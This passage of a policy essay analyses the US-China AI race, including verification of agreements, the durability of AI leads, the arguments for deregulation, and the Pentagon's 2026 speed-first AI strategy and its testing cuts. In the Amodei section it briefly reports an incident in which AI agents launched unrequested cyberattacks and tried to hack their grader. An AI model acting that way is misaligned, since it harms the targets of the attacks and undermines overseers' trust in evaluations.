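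The agreement lacked detail. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the White House did not define an incident. The White House fact sheet said that Xi had agreed to use Trump's term, "super intelligence", but Xinhua, China's state news agency, used "AI" in its announcement, *Urgent* (2026). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, added that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", which seems to rule out any international body with the power to inspect.

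The gaps remained two months later. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff the channel or what a government should do after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries lack shared criteria for when to give notice, and that one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. A warning channel exists mainly to prevent that mistake, so the lack of shared criteria is a serious weakness.

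Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed on human control of military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him describing the agreement in several ways that differ in meaning. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions", and that no major operation should start without human involvement. Under the third version, a commander could approve an operation and let software choose every target in it.

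China's account was vaguer. According to Xiong's (2026) Xinhua report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. The report does not mention military decisions. Biden and Xi had made a narrower but clearer statement in November 2024, affirming that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

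Little seems to have followed so far. By November 17, neither government had given a separate date for the November round of the dialogue, and there seems to be no public report that it took place. Udinmwen (2026) wrote on November 28 in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the promise would work. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

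The competition continued in the meantime. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers can rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said that the agreement on human control would survive the competition, and that keeping the lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

The talks could make each side a little more confident about what the other will do, which helps when G is below c. They have barely changed G or M. The chip restrictions may reduce the US loss from falling behind by making that outcome less likely, but Chinese planners could well see them as an attempt to keep China permanently weaker, and hurry in response.

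### The sceptics' case on verification and cheating

A sceptic can accept that both countries would be better off testing and still refuse to sign anything. The value of an agreement depends on how well each side can check that the other is keeping it, and AI is unusually hard to check. Satellites can count missile silos, but a drone that waits for a human to approve each strike may look exactly like one that does not, and an army could switch between the two with a software update after the inspectors have left. Testing is hardly easier to check, because a government can show inspectors good results for one version of a system and deploy another.

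Better inspection would help, but it could expose a state's weaknesses. To prove that a military system works as promised, the state might have to show a rival how it works and where it fails. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have argued that arms control in general is so rare because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating can also reveal enough to make an attack easier.

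The sceptics have a strong example in the Soviet Union, which signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. The treaty had no inspection system, and much of the work could pass for civilian research. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the violation only in 1992. AI shares both features that made this possible, since its civilian and military uses overlap and outsiders see little of the work.

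Sceptics also worry that an agreement would bind one side more than the other. Congress, courts, journalists and whistleblowers would probably expose a large American violation eventually. China has no independent press or opposition to expose a Chinese one. A democracy that signs could therefore end up testing alone, which scores −5 in the table.

The game gives some idea of how good inspection has to be. In the first set of numbers, a state that secretly deploys while its rival tests gains 4 but loses 3 by skipping the tests. If the rival finds out in time to deploy as well, the cheater still loses the 3 but doesn't gain the 4. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time is above 25%, so even rather poor inspection could be enough. But if the cheater loses only 0.5 by skipping the tests, that chance has to be above 87.5%. Inspection therefore has to be better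 when governments think testing matters less. The honest state also loses 5 each time cheating succeeds, so it may want much better odds than these before it signs.

Governments could monitor large AI projects to some extent, because training a frontier model takes many chips and a lot of electricity. That would help with an agreement about building models, but much less with one about how an army uses a model it already has. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom EconoTimes also cites, suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could slow even that.

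Some promises need little checking because each side has its own reasons to keep them. If a mistake would cost a state more than either G or M, it will test no matter what it thinks its rival is doing, and an agreement to test only confirms what it would do anyway. Self-interest may not be enough to keep nuclear launches under human control, though. No government wants a software error to start a nuclear war, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that all nuclear powers would keep to such a limit. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions, and think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. A government that fears losing its weapons in a first strike may decide that waiting for a human is riskier than automating the launch.

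## Deciding whether faster deployment brings a lasting advantage

The advantage a state gains by deploying AI first depends on how long it stays ahead and what it can do in that time. A lead of a few months could decide a war that started during those months, but in most other fields a rival would catch up.

### The case for speed

People who want fast deployment make a good point that organisations learn by using a system. An organisation cannot tell in advance which tasks a new system will do well, how staff will misuse it or what data it will lack. It gets most of the benefit only after it has found these things out through use, changed its procedures and trained its people. A rival that buys the same software two years later still has to do all of this work. In *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, an essay for the Stimson Center, Klaassen and McDonald (2026) credit such learning with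 America's twentieth-century lead in cars, aerospace and microelectronics. They think the country lost much of it by moving production abroad.

In war, a late adopter may lose before it has time to learn. In 1866 Prussian infantry had breech-loading rifles, so they could fire several times as fast as the Austrians and reload lying down. Austria lost the war in seven weeks and only then began to re-equip its whole army. But Prussia had adopted its rifle in 1841 and trained with it for years, and in 1870 France lost to Prussia despite having a newer and better rifle. These wars show that adopting late can be disastrous, but they are better evidence for long practice than for adopting quickly.

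The most ambitious argument for speed is that AI could improve itself. If AI can do AI research, the country with the best AI will build the next generation sooner, and that generation will speed up the research again. A lead of a few months when this begins could grow until no rival can close it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *The Free World Must Prevail* that superintelligence would give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". He also wanted a lead for safety, because two countries in a close race would both have to abandon caution.

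### Slowing down while staying ahead

Amodei wants democracies to lead in AI and frontier development to slow down. In September 2026, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by an incident at OpenAI in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for and tried to hack the system grading them.

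Amodei's plan would let companies keep training models, but each company would give outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its competitors did. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

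He also agreed with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, and argued that American companies could slow down only by as much as they were ahead. This resembles the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. American companies may have little room to slow down, since Anthropic had warned in July that Chinese rivals were closing the gap through unauthorised distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), as Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*.

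Amodei therefore wanted to widen the lead as well as use it. He asked Washington not to sell China advanced chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony". Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the measures that would let the United States slow down without losing its lead could also make a shared slowdown harder to negotiate.

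Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he objects that Amodei never explains what the lead is in. A higher benchmark score does not produce drones without minerals, engineers and supply chains. Bauschard would rather ask whether a particular advantage works outside a test, overcomes the other side's countermeasures and lasts beyond the next model release. These are good questions to ask anyone who says China is ahead or about to be.

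Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape human control and then assuming that China's AI would obey China. This objection is less convincing because, in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects would risk losing control of their AI, and that they could dominate democracies militarily if they kept control.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) added a proposal for legal speed limits to prevent full self-improvement, but still insisted that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Both essays are about developing new models, so a government could support slowing that development and still deploy the models it already has as quickly as it liked.

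### No finish line, and knowledge that leaks

In May, *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), answered much of the case for speed. They accept that an American lead is worth having but think its benefits are smaller and more temporary than talk of a race suggests.

Like Scott, Arbel and Tokson think an AI race has no finish line. They argue that a country could win permanently only by disabling its rival, through conquest, the destruction of its AI research or a threat of annihilation. They think officials who have this in mind should say so openly instead of hiding it behind phrases like "speed wins", which Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, has used about military AI. Their argument is strong against the idea of permanent victory, but weaker against the idea that a temporary advantage can matter if it comes at the right moment. Prussia's rifles gave it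 such an advantage over Austria, which could have caught up with a few more years.

Arbel and Tokson also argue that knowledge about AI leaks so easily that a leader who speeds up may speed up its rivals too. Their main example is o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, released in September 2024. A reasoning model uses extra computing power to work through a problem before answering. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but competitors learned from the release that the approach worked, so they knew where to put their effort. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model of its own.

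Rivals can also catch up through published research, distillation and espionage. Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. Anthropic has documented distillation campaigns in which three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Arbel and Tokson expect espionage because AI companies' security is often too weak to stop a determined state.

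A follower can copy a model in only four months and still remain behind. OpenAI had announced o3, the successor to o1, before R1 came out. Copying may also become harder if companies keep their best models for internal use, because rivals need a model's outputs to distil it. Without them, rivals would have to steal the model or work out the methods themselves.

In the economy, Arbel and Tokson see few of the network effects that let one company take a whole market. A telephone network becomes more useful as more people join it, but someone who uses a chatbot can switch to a cheaper one and lose little. They admit there are strong arguments on both sides. One of these is foreign buyers' dependence on one country's technology, which worried Beall.

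Some leads last for decades. Arbel and Tokson cite those in stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on advanced chips. These leads depend on factories, enormous investment and practical knowledge that engineers pick up on the job and cannot easily write down. AI research, by contrast, spreads through papers, public access to models and researchers who change employers.

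The lithography example complicates Arbel and Tokson's case, because EUV machines help to make the chips on which companies train frontier models. Anthropic calls computing power the most important ingredient in developing these models and says that democracies have a substantial lead in it. An American lead in software might therefore last months while a lead in chips lasted years. Arbel and Tokson largely accept this, and say that policymakers may be right to seek a sustainable lead through chip design, lithography, data centres and power generation.

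### Whether self-improvement changes the answer

Arbel and Tokson argued that self-improving AI would produce a durable lead only if its gains grew exponentially, which they doubted. Technologies usually run into diminishing returns, and each further step in AI performance has tended to need several times as much computing power as the one before. They expected hardware, industrial capacity and electricity to eventually become the limits, and China has the advantage in some of these. Klaassen and McDonald report that China added roughly 600 terawatt-hours of electricity demand in a single year, compared with about 130 in the United States. Arbel and Tokson thought that even if a leader pulled away, its competitors would soon catch up once their own systems began to improve themselves.

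Much better evidence appeared six months later. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR estimated that the combined test score of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

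METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI is making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

Two 2026 articles weaken the argument from diminishing returns. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on that study, calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

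A lasting lead of the kind Aschenbrenner described probably requires progress that keeps doubling in speed, and one doubling does not show that this will happen. METR's score also comes mostly from tasks with clear goals and checkable answers, and the public version of its report omits key evidence for ruling out faster growth in computing power as the cause of the speedup.

METR studied one American company, so its findings cannot show whether Chinese companies would catch up. But they do show that the same short delay gives the leader a bigger advantage when progress is faster. The score rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 a year afterwards. A rival following the same path six months later would have been about 7.5 points behind at the old pace and would be about 14.5 behind at the new one. The rival closes the gap if progress levels off, but if progress keeps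 accelerating, the gap keeps growing and the leader might be able to do something irreversible before the rival catches up.

AI self-improvement is the best reason to think that Arbel and Tokson could be wrong, and it is a stronger reason now than when they wrote. But it mainly concerns laboratories, chips and protecting models from theft, and it gives a benefits office no new reason to deploy AI faster.

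### Ding's theory of diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that the country that spreads a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, most widely through its economy gains a larger lasting advantage, even if another country reached the breakthrough first. He rejects the common view that countries rise by dominating new, fast-growing industries. Spreading a technology this widely takes many people with ordinary engineering skills, and institutions that train them and connect them with employers.

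In the late nineteenth century, for example, German companies led the world in synthetic dyes, and Germany had many of the best research chemists. The United States invented less but trained more chemical engineers, who could design and run large plants. In *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race*, Schneider and Mittelsteadt draw on Ding's work to explain how these engineers helped the United States overcome its "invention deficit" by applying European discoveries in many industries.

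Diffusion can be very slow. Ding writes that more than five decades passed between the key innovations in electricity and a significant change in manufacturing productivity. Many factories at first replaced their steam engine with one large electric motor and changed nothing else. They gained much more once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor around the work. A public office that adds a chatbot to an old procedure may be making the same mistake as those factories.

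Both camps can cite this theory. People who put speed first can argue that a country wins by using a technology widely, and that it should start now because this takes decades. Schneider and Mittelsteadt also infer that regulation should be light, since firms need room to experiment. People who put values first can reply that the hard part is training people and reforming institutions, so six months of testing would hardly matter over fifty years. These positions are largely compatible, because an agency can start early with a small trial and still refuse to let an untested system decide claims.

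Ding's theory has limits as a guide to AI. It is based on a handful of industrial revolutions, and AI may spread much faster than electricity did because, unlike electricity, it can help redesign factories and teach their workers. The theory also explains how countries grow rich and powerful over decades, so it isn't a guide to what a military should buy for a war next year.

### Deploying quickly and deploying well

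Writers who agree that deployment will decide the AI race disagree about what kind of deployment counts. *The AI race belongs to those who deploy it quickly* (2026), a Straits Times opinion article by Bruno Sergi, argues that using AI matters far more than inventing it. His examples, both from government, are India's BHASHINI platform, which lets citizens use public services in more than 22 local languages, and Japanese ministries, which began giving civil servants generative AI tools in 2026. Both projects could be very useful, but they would be just as useful if no other country were competing.

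Klaassen and McDonald also think that deployment matters more than having the best model, and that China may be years ahead. They point to its 18 fully automated port terminals, with 27 more under construction, and to DeepSeek's spread to 260 hospitals. But they conclude that the race is "not to deploy fastest, but to deploy best". For democracies, that means independent testing, open rules and help for workers whose jobs change, because people who distrust a system will resist using it.

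Counting deployments is not enough, because by their own figures a country could double its deployments and gain very little. They put the share of American and European firms that have integrated AI into their work at only 40%, and cite an MIT report that found no measurable effect on profit or loss from 95% of AI deployments in the United States.

Just Security's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* makes a similar argument and suggests a practical model. In the 1930s, the Rural Electrification Administration held events across rural America to show people that electricity was safe and useful, and the essay proposes that libraries do the same for AI.

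China is the weak point in the argument for trusted deployment because, by Klaassen and McDonald's account, it has moved fast with much weaker protection for privacy and civil liberties. They answer that a democracy that did the same would face a backlash and lawsuits. That is plausible for hospitals and benefits offices, where the public can object, but they do not measure how much time trust saves. Trust also matters less in an army, where a commander can order soldiers to use a system, so the better reason for testing there is that the system may fail.

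### From "race" to "deregulate"

Politicians often treat the existence of an AI race as sufficient reason for fewer rules. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Supporters warned that the United States would lose to China without it, but it did not become law. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" and defines it as the belief that every month gained by moving faster does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight.

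Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, accepts the goal of national security but rejects three claims that would all have to be true for deregulation to achieve it: that the extra speed would produce a durable lead, that rules slow innovation a lot, and that racing without safeguards would make the country safer overall.

He points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months, and argues that it makes little sense to give up permanent safety for an advantage that disappears so soon. He also says that clear rules reduce uncertainty, and that companies report that well-designed governance helps them develop products. He expects deregulation to leave a country more exposed to cyberattacks and machine-made propaganda now, to biological weapons later, and eventually to AI that nobody can control.

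Abiri is least convincing on the cost of rules. As he notes, much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns the environment. One review he cites found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. That finding may not apply to AI, because carmakers know how to measure exhaust fumes, while AI companies and regulators still disagree about how to measure many of AI's risks. His claim that environmental standards created the electric carmakers Tesla and BYD also leaves out subsidies and many other factors. Rules that are "well-designed" may well cost little, but legislatures do not always write them that way.

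Defenders of deregulation can also use his evidence to support their own case. If the American lead is only a few months, a year-long licensing process could erase it, and self-improvement could make those months very valuable. Schneider and Mittelsteadt add that licences tend to raise prices and keep out new competitors, which would slow the diffusion that both camps want. House Speaker Johnson has said that AI companies can regulate themselves (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). This is the weakest part of the reply, because Amodei, who runs one of those companies, says that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom.

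The disagreement is easier to settle for a particular rule than for regulation in general. An evaluator working inside a company during training may delay a model by days, whereas a ban on new data centres could set development back by years. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimates that safety advocates' concrete demands would affect the race by perhaps 1 to 2%. This is a blogger's rough estimate and does not cover a pause, but it shows that a rule can be worth having even to someone who cares only about the lead.

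Arbel and Tokson want governments to weigh AI rules as they weigh rules for medicines, power plants and cars, counting the lead over China as one of the benefits. This weighing often gives a different result for government AI than for AI companies. A legislature that removed a claimant's right to appeal a benefits decision might save an agency some money, but it would not help an American laboratory stay ahead of a Chinese one.

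## Reading what a speed-first programme counts as success: the Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy

Hegseth's phrase "speed wins" comes from the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a six-page memorandum he signed on January 9, 2026. In it, the Department of War (2026) set out to become an "AI-first" fighting force, and Hegseth told officials what to report each month, which results would bring them money and who could overrule an objection. Those orders are a better guide than the slogan to what the Pentagon would count as winning.

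### The bet on speed

Hegseth wrote that military AI will be a race "for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins". He told officials to treat moving too slowly as more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, but AI researchers use the word to mean getting a system to do what its designers intend. He probably meant that it is better to have a system now that sometimes does the wrong thing than a more reliable one later.

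In the two-state game, this amounts to saying that M, the loss from falling behind, is greater than c, the expected harm from an untested system. That may be true of a particular system, but Hegseth said it about all military AI, and a mistake would do far more harm in some of the seven "Pace-Setting Projects" he launched than in others.

| Project | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Elite units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with and against AI |
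| Agent Network | AI agents help to manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes |
| Ender's Foundry | AI-driven simulations speed up development and operations |
| Open Arsenal | Technical intelligence leads to new weapons "in hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Deterrence relies on changing pressure instead of fixed positions |
| GenAI.mil | Three million staff get commercial AI models |
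| Enterprise Agents | AI agents take on office work |

If GenAI.mil drafts a bad job description, someone can rewrite it. If an agent picks the wrong target, people may die before anyone notices.

### Why the Pentagon wanted to hurry

The Pentagon had good reasons to be impatient. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, thinks the department has long deployed too little AI. His deputy James Mazol said that only about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI when Trump's second term began, and that they relied on "homebrew, bespoke models" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). When companies release better models every few months, a model that takes a year to approve is out of date by the time it is approved.

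The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, has often criticised the Pentagon but still agrees that adversaries are investing heavily in military AI. The Pentagon's top AI officer answered calls to slow AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach" (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

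Michael also has limited control over the armed services, which pay for much of their research from their own budgets. GAO warned in February that he had little guarantee their projects matched his priorities, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Pentagon’s Tech Czar Warned of Innovation Mismatch by Watchdog* (2026). Deadlines and monthly reports are an ordinary way to get a large organisation working towards the same goals.

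Hegseth gave the broader argument in a November 2025 speech, quoted in Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026): "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." In other words, the Pentagon should tolerate more failed purchases so that troops don't go without equipment they need. This makes sense when projects fail in trials, but a system that fails after it reaches the troops adds to the operational risk Hegseth wants to reduce.

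### What officials have to report

Hegseth asked for more than speed, but he was much more specific about speed than about anything else.

| Subject | Measure | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| The seven projects | Deployment velocity and operational cycle time | Every month |
| First demonstration by each project's intended users | Whether it takes place | Within six months, by July 9 |
| New commercial models | Days from public release to military deployment | 30 at most |
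| At least three more projects from each service, command and agency | Rank by speed and impact | Every month |
| Future funding | Usage and "mission impact" | No date |
| Choice of models | "Model objectivity", alongside the 30-day rule | Objectivity benchmarks within 90 days |

Hegseth did not define deployment velocity, which is roughly how fast a system gets into use, or cycle time, which is how long one round of a task or an update takes.

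He counts more than speed. He told officials to get tools to operators and collect their feedback "within days not years", and to base funding mainly on usage and mission impact. Under these rules, a tool that arrived quickly but did nothing for its mission should lose its funding.

But mission impact is the hardest of these to measure, because somebody has to define the mission and compare a unit that has the tool with one that doesn't. A computer can count log-ins and days to deployment from the first week. Hegseth made velocity and cycle time the focus of the monthly reports on the seven projects, so the measures that are easy to count will probably get most of the attention.

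He did not ask for data on how often a system is wrong, how many civilians it harms, whether its use breaks the law or how often staff catch its mistakes. Officials could include some of this under mission impact, and the classified annexes may contain more. The law of war and other Pentagon rules still apply. But project leaders have to report velocity every month and never have to report errors, which gives them an obvious reason to focus on velocity.

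Suppose one team takes 20 days to deploy a tool that gets 4% of its answers wrong, while another takes 50 days and gets the error rate down to 1%. Each tool answers 10,000 requests a month. The faster team has the better velocity report. By the end of a year, its tool has answered about 10,000 more requests than the slower team's, but it has made about 4,600 mistakes, compared with 1,050.

Hegseth could reply that the faster team will learn from its users. If it cuts its error rate to 1% after one month in the field, it makes only about 1,450 mistakes and helps people a month sooner. For office work, that may well be a good trade. But the team can fix only the errors that someone notices, so to learn quickly it needs the error count that Hegseth left out.

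The memorandum's penalties also mostly encourage faster adoption of AI. An official who refuses a data request from the Pentagon's AI office has to justify the refusal within seven days. Exercises that don't "meaningfully incorporate" AI face a funding review. Hegseth set no comparable review for an official who approves a system that later fails.

### The Barrier Removal Board

Hegseth told Michael to set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. His list of possible blockers includes contracting, security approvals for software, and test and evaluation. The department's own news service reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that he now called such barriers "operational risks" rather than inconveniences.

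Some barriers should be removed. If the Army has already approved a piece of software as secure, the Navy may not need to repeat the whole process, and Hegseth wanted the services to accept each other's approvals faster. Skipping a test is different, because nobody may know what it would have found.

The board cannot waive the law that requires realistic testing of major weapons before full production, but much of the Pentagon's protection against faulty AI has a weaker legal basis. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, explains that a defence secretary adopted the department's AI ethical principles by memorandum in 2020, and that a deputy secretary built its "Responsible AI" programme on them by another memorandum in 2021. A later secretary can change such policies without asking Congress.

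The board also adds to an awkward concentration of duties. The AI office both oversees Responsible AI and sets the speed measures. It reported directly to the deputy secretary until August 2025 and now reports to Michael, who also set up the board and receives the monthly progress reports. He may use this power sensibly, but a published list of the board's waivers would help Congress check whether the board is removing duplicate paperwork or useful tests.

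### How a measure stops working

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government uses it to control people. This is now called Goodhart's law, and it is usually stated more simply as the rule that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. A measure works because it normally goes along with something people want. Once rewards depend on the number, people look for the easiest way to raise it, which may do little to bring about the result it was meant to track.

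The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil on December 9, 2025, with a pop-up that read "I want YOU to use AI". The message was so unexpected that one senior Army official's office wondered whether an adversary had hacked its computers, DefenseScoop reported. Hegseth then ordered everyone in the department to log in and start using GenAI.mil for their work "immediately", in a memo quoted in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

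When people choose a tool freely, the number of users is some evidence of how useful it is. After an order to log in, that number also reflects how many people obeyed, and the easiest way to obey is to open the tool once.

An earlier and more expensive case is the "middle tier" of defence acquisition, which Congress created in 2015 so that the services could produce prototypes or field new equipment within about five years. In 2026 GAO found that the middle-tier programmes it reviewed were ending without anything troops could use in the field, MeriTalk reports. The Pentagon plans to spend at least $49 billion on 23 of the most expensive ones. GAO did not accuse managers of manipulating the schedule, but a programme that finishes on time with nothing usable has met the wrong target. GAO recommended that programmes start with mature technology or develop immature technology separately, and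 the department agreed.

### What GenAI.mil's numbers show

GenAI.mil grew quickly, passing one million unique users within two months of its launch, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. By April it had 1.2 million users, and staff had built about 100,000 AI agents with it (DefenseScoop, 2026). In early July it had almost 1.7 million users, according to Kelley's (2026) *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*.

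In late September, officials were still giving the platform's total number of users as 1.7 million. That same week, Graham reported a senior official's statement that more than 2 million people had used it in a single week. The weekly count cannot exceed the total, so the 1.7 million figure was probably out of date, unless the officials were counting different things.

The starting point is uncertain too. According to DefenseScoop (2026), Mazol dated the earlier figure of 80,000 users to the start of Trump's second term in January 2025, but Michael dated it to December. If Mazol is right, some of the growth may have happened before GenAI.mil existed.

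Counts also change their meaning as people repeat them. In June, The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* described the 1.5 million as daily users. Three months later, Mazol said about half a million people used generative AI "pretty much every day". That is 29% of the 1.7 million, or about one in six of the whole workforce.

The platform's half a million regular users are probably the best evidence that it is useful, since people seldom return every day to a tool that wastes their time, even if their superiors want them to. Total activity looks more modest. In June the Department of War reported "tens of millions of prompts" from 1.6 million people over six months. That could mean anything from 20 million to 99 million prompts, or between 12 and 62 per person. Many of these people had joined only recently, so the average understates how much established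 users use the platform, but it suggests that a large share of the 1.6 million had barely used it.

The department also said that staff had cut many tasks "from months to days". If so, that is a real mission impact, but checking it would require measuring the quality of the work as well as the time it took. For example, Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, says that officials boasted of using GenAI.mil to write reports for Congress. Congress asks for these reports so that it can supervise the Pentagon, so producing them faster helps only if they are accurate and complete.

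Cameron Stanley, who runs the AI office, told the conference where Mazol spoke that he was scared by companies putting AI "into everything", mainly because there was not enough computing capacity. He wanted models of the right size for each job. A funding rule based partly on usage and a rule that favours the latest models both encourage the opposite.

### Whether the Pentagon met its deadlines

ChatGPT's delayed arrival on GenAI.mil shows how hard the 30-day rule was to carry out. OpenAI announced on February 9 that the model was coming to the platform (OpenAI, *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026). In June the company expected it in "early July" (Konkel and Kelley, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*, 2026). It arrived, along with xAI's Grok, on August 31, 203 days after the announcement.

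This shows that getting a new supplier onto the platform took far longer than a month, but it does not prove that the Pentagon broke its rule, which runs from a model's public release and may be easier to follow once a supplier is on the platform. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reported that the delay included months of security testing. The Pentagon therefore kept at least one of the checks that Hegseth had listed as possible blockers. That is reassuring, although security testing shows whether a system protects data, not whether its answers are right.

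Hegseth also wanted GenAI.mil to offer leading models at every classification level, but in September Mazol still described the secret and top secret networks as the next step. There seems to be no public account of whether all seven projects held the six-month demonstrations due by July 9. Congress therefore has a user count for the office chatbot but little information about projects such as Agent Network, where mistakes would matter far more.

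### Cuts to the independent testing office

Someone outside a project could collect the evidence that its leader has no reason to collect. For weapons, that is the job of the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983. In May 2025, seven months before the AI strategy, Hegseth ordered the office cut from 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

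Hegseth said the office had redundant functions that slowed the delivery of good weapons, and he expected to save $300 million a year. Robert Behler, who led the office during Trump's first term, said 30 people could not do the work, CBS News reported. The Pentagon seems to have partly agreed, because the number of posts had risen to 45 by January 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025.

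Part of that fall is harmless, because some programmes had finished testing and the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others. But the office also decided that other programmes no longer needed its oversight, and in February 2026 it covered only 15 of about 110 active middle-tier efforts. The reorganisation also abolished the directorate that handled emerging technologies, according to Military Times, though new units for cyber and space grew faster than most of the office.

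The remaining staff told GAO that they had too many programmes, sometimes in fields they did not know, and that this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented flaws. Staff have an interest in saying so, and GAO did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with a flaw the office missed. The lack of an identified case is only slightly reassuring, because an office with fewer testers will also find fewer flaws.

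In August 2026, members of Congress complained that the office had removed its annual reports from public view. A Pentagon official said that adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The worry is reasonable because AI makes it much easier to combine scattered details. But many of the reports had been public for years, and on August 17 POGO, a watchdog group, found that the Pentagon had removed only the links and the files were still on its website. POGO has since posted its own copies. Withholding future reports would deprive voters of more information than removing the old ones denies China.

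### Learning from mistakes

GAO's October report found a similar staff shortage in Responsible AI. The Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, but the office that promotes their safe use had filled only three of its ten authorised posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

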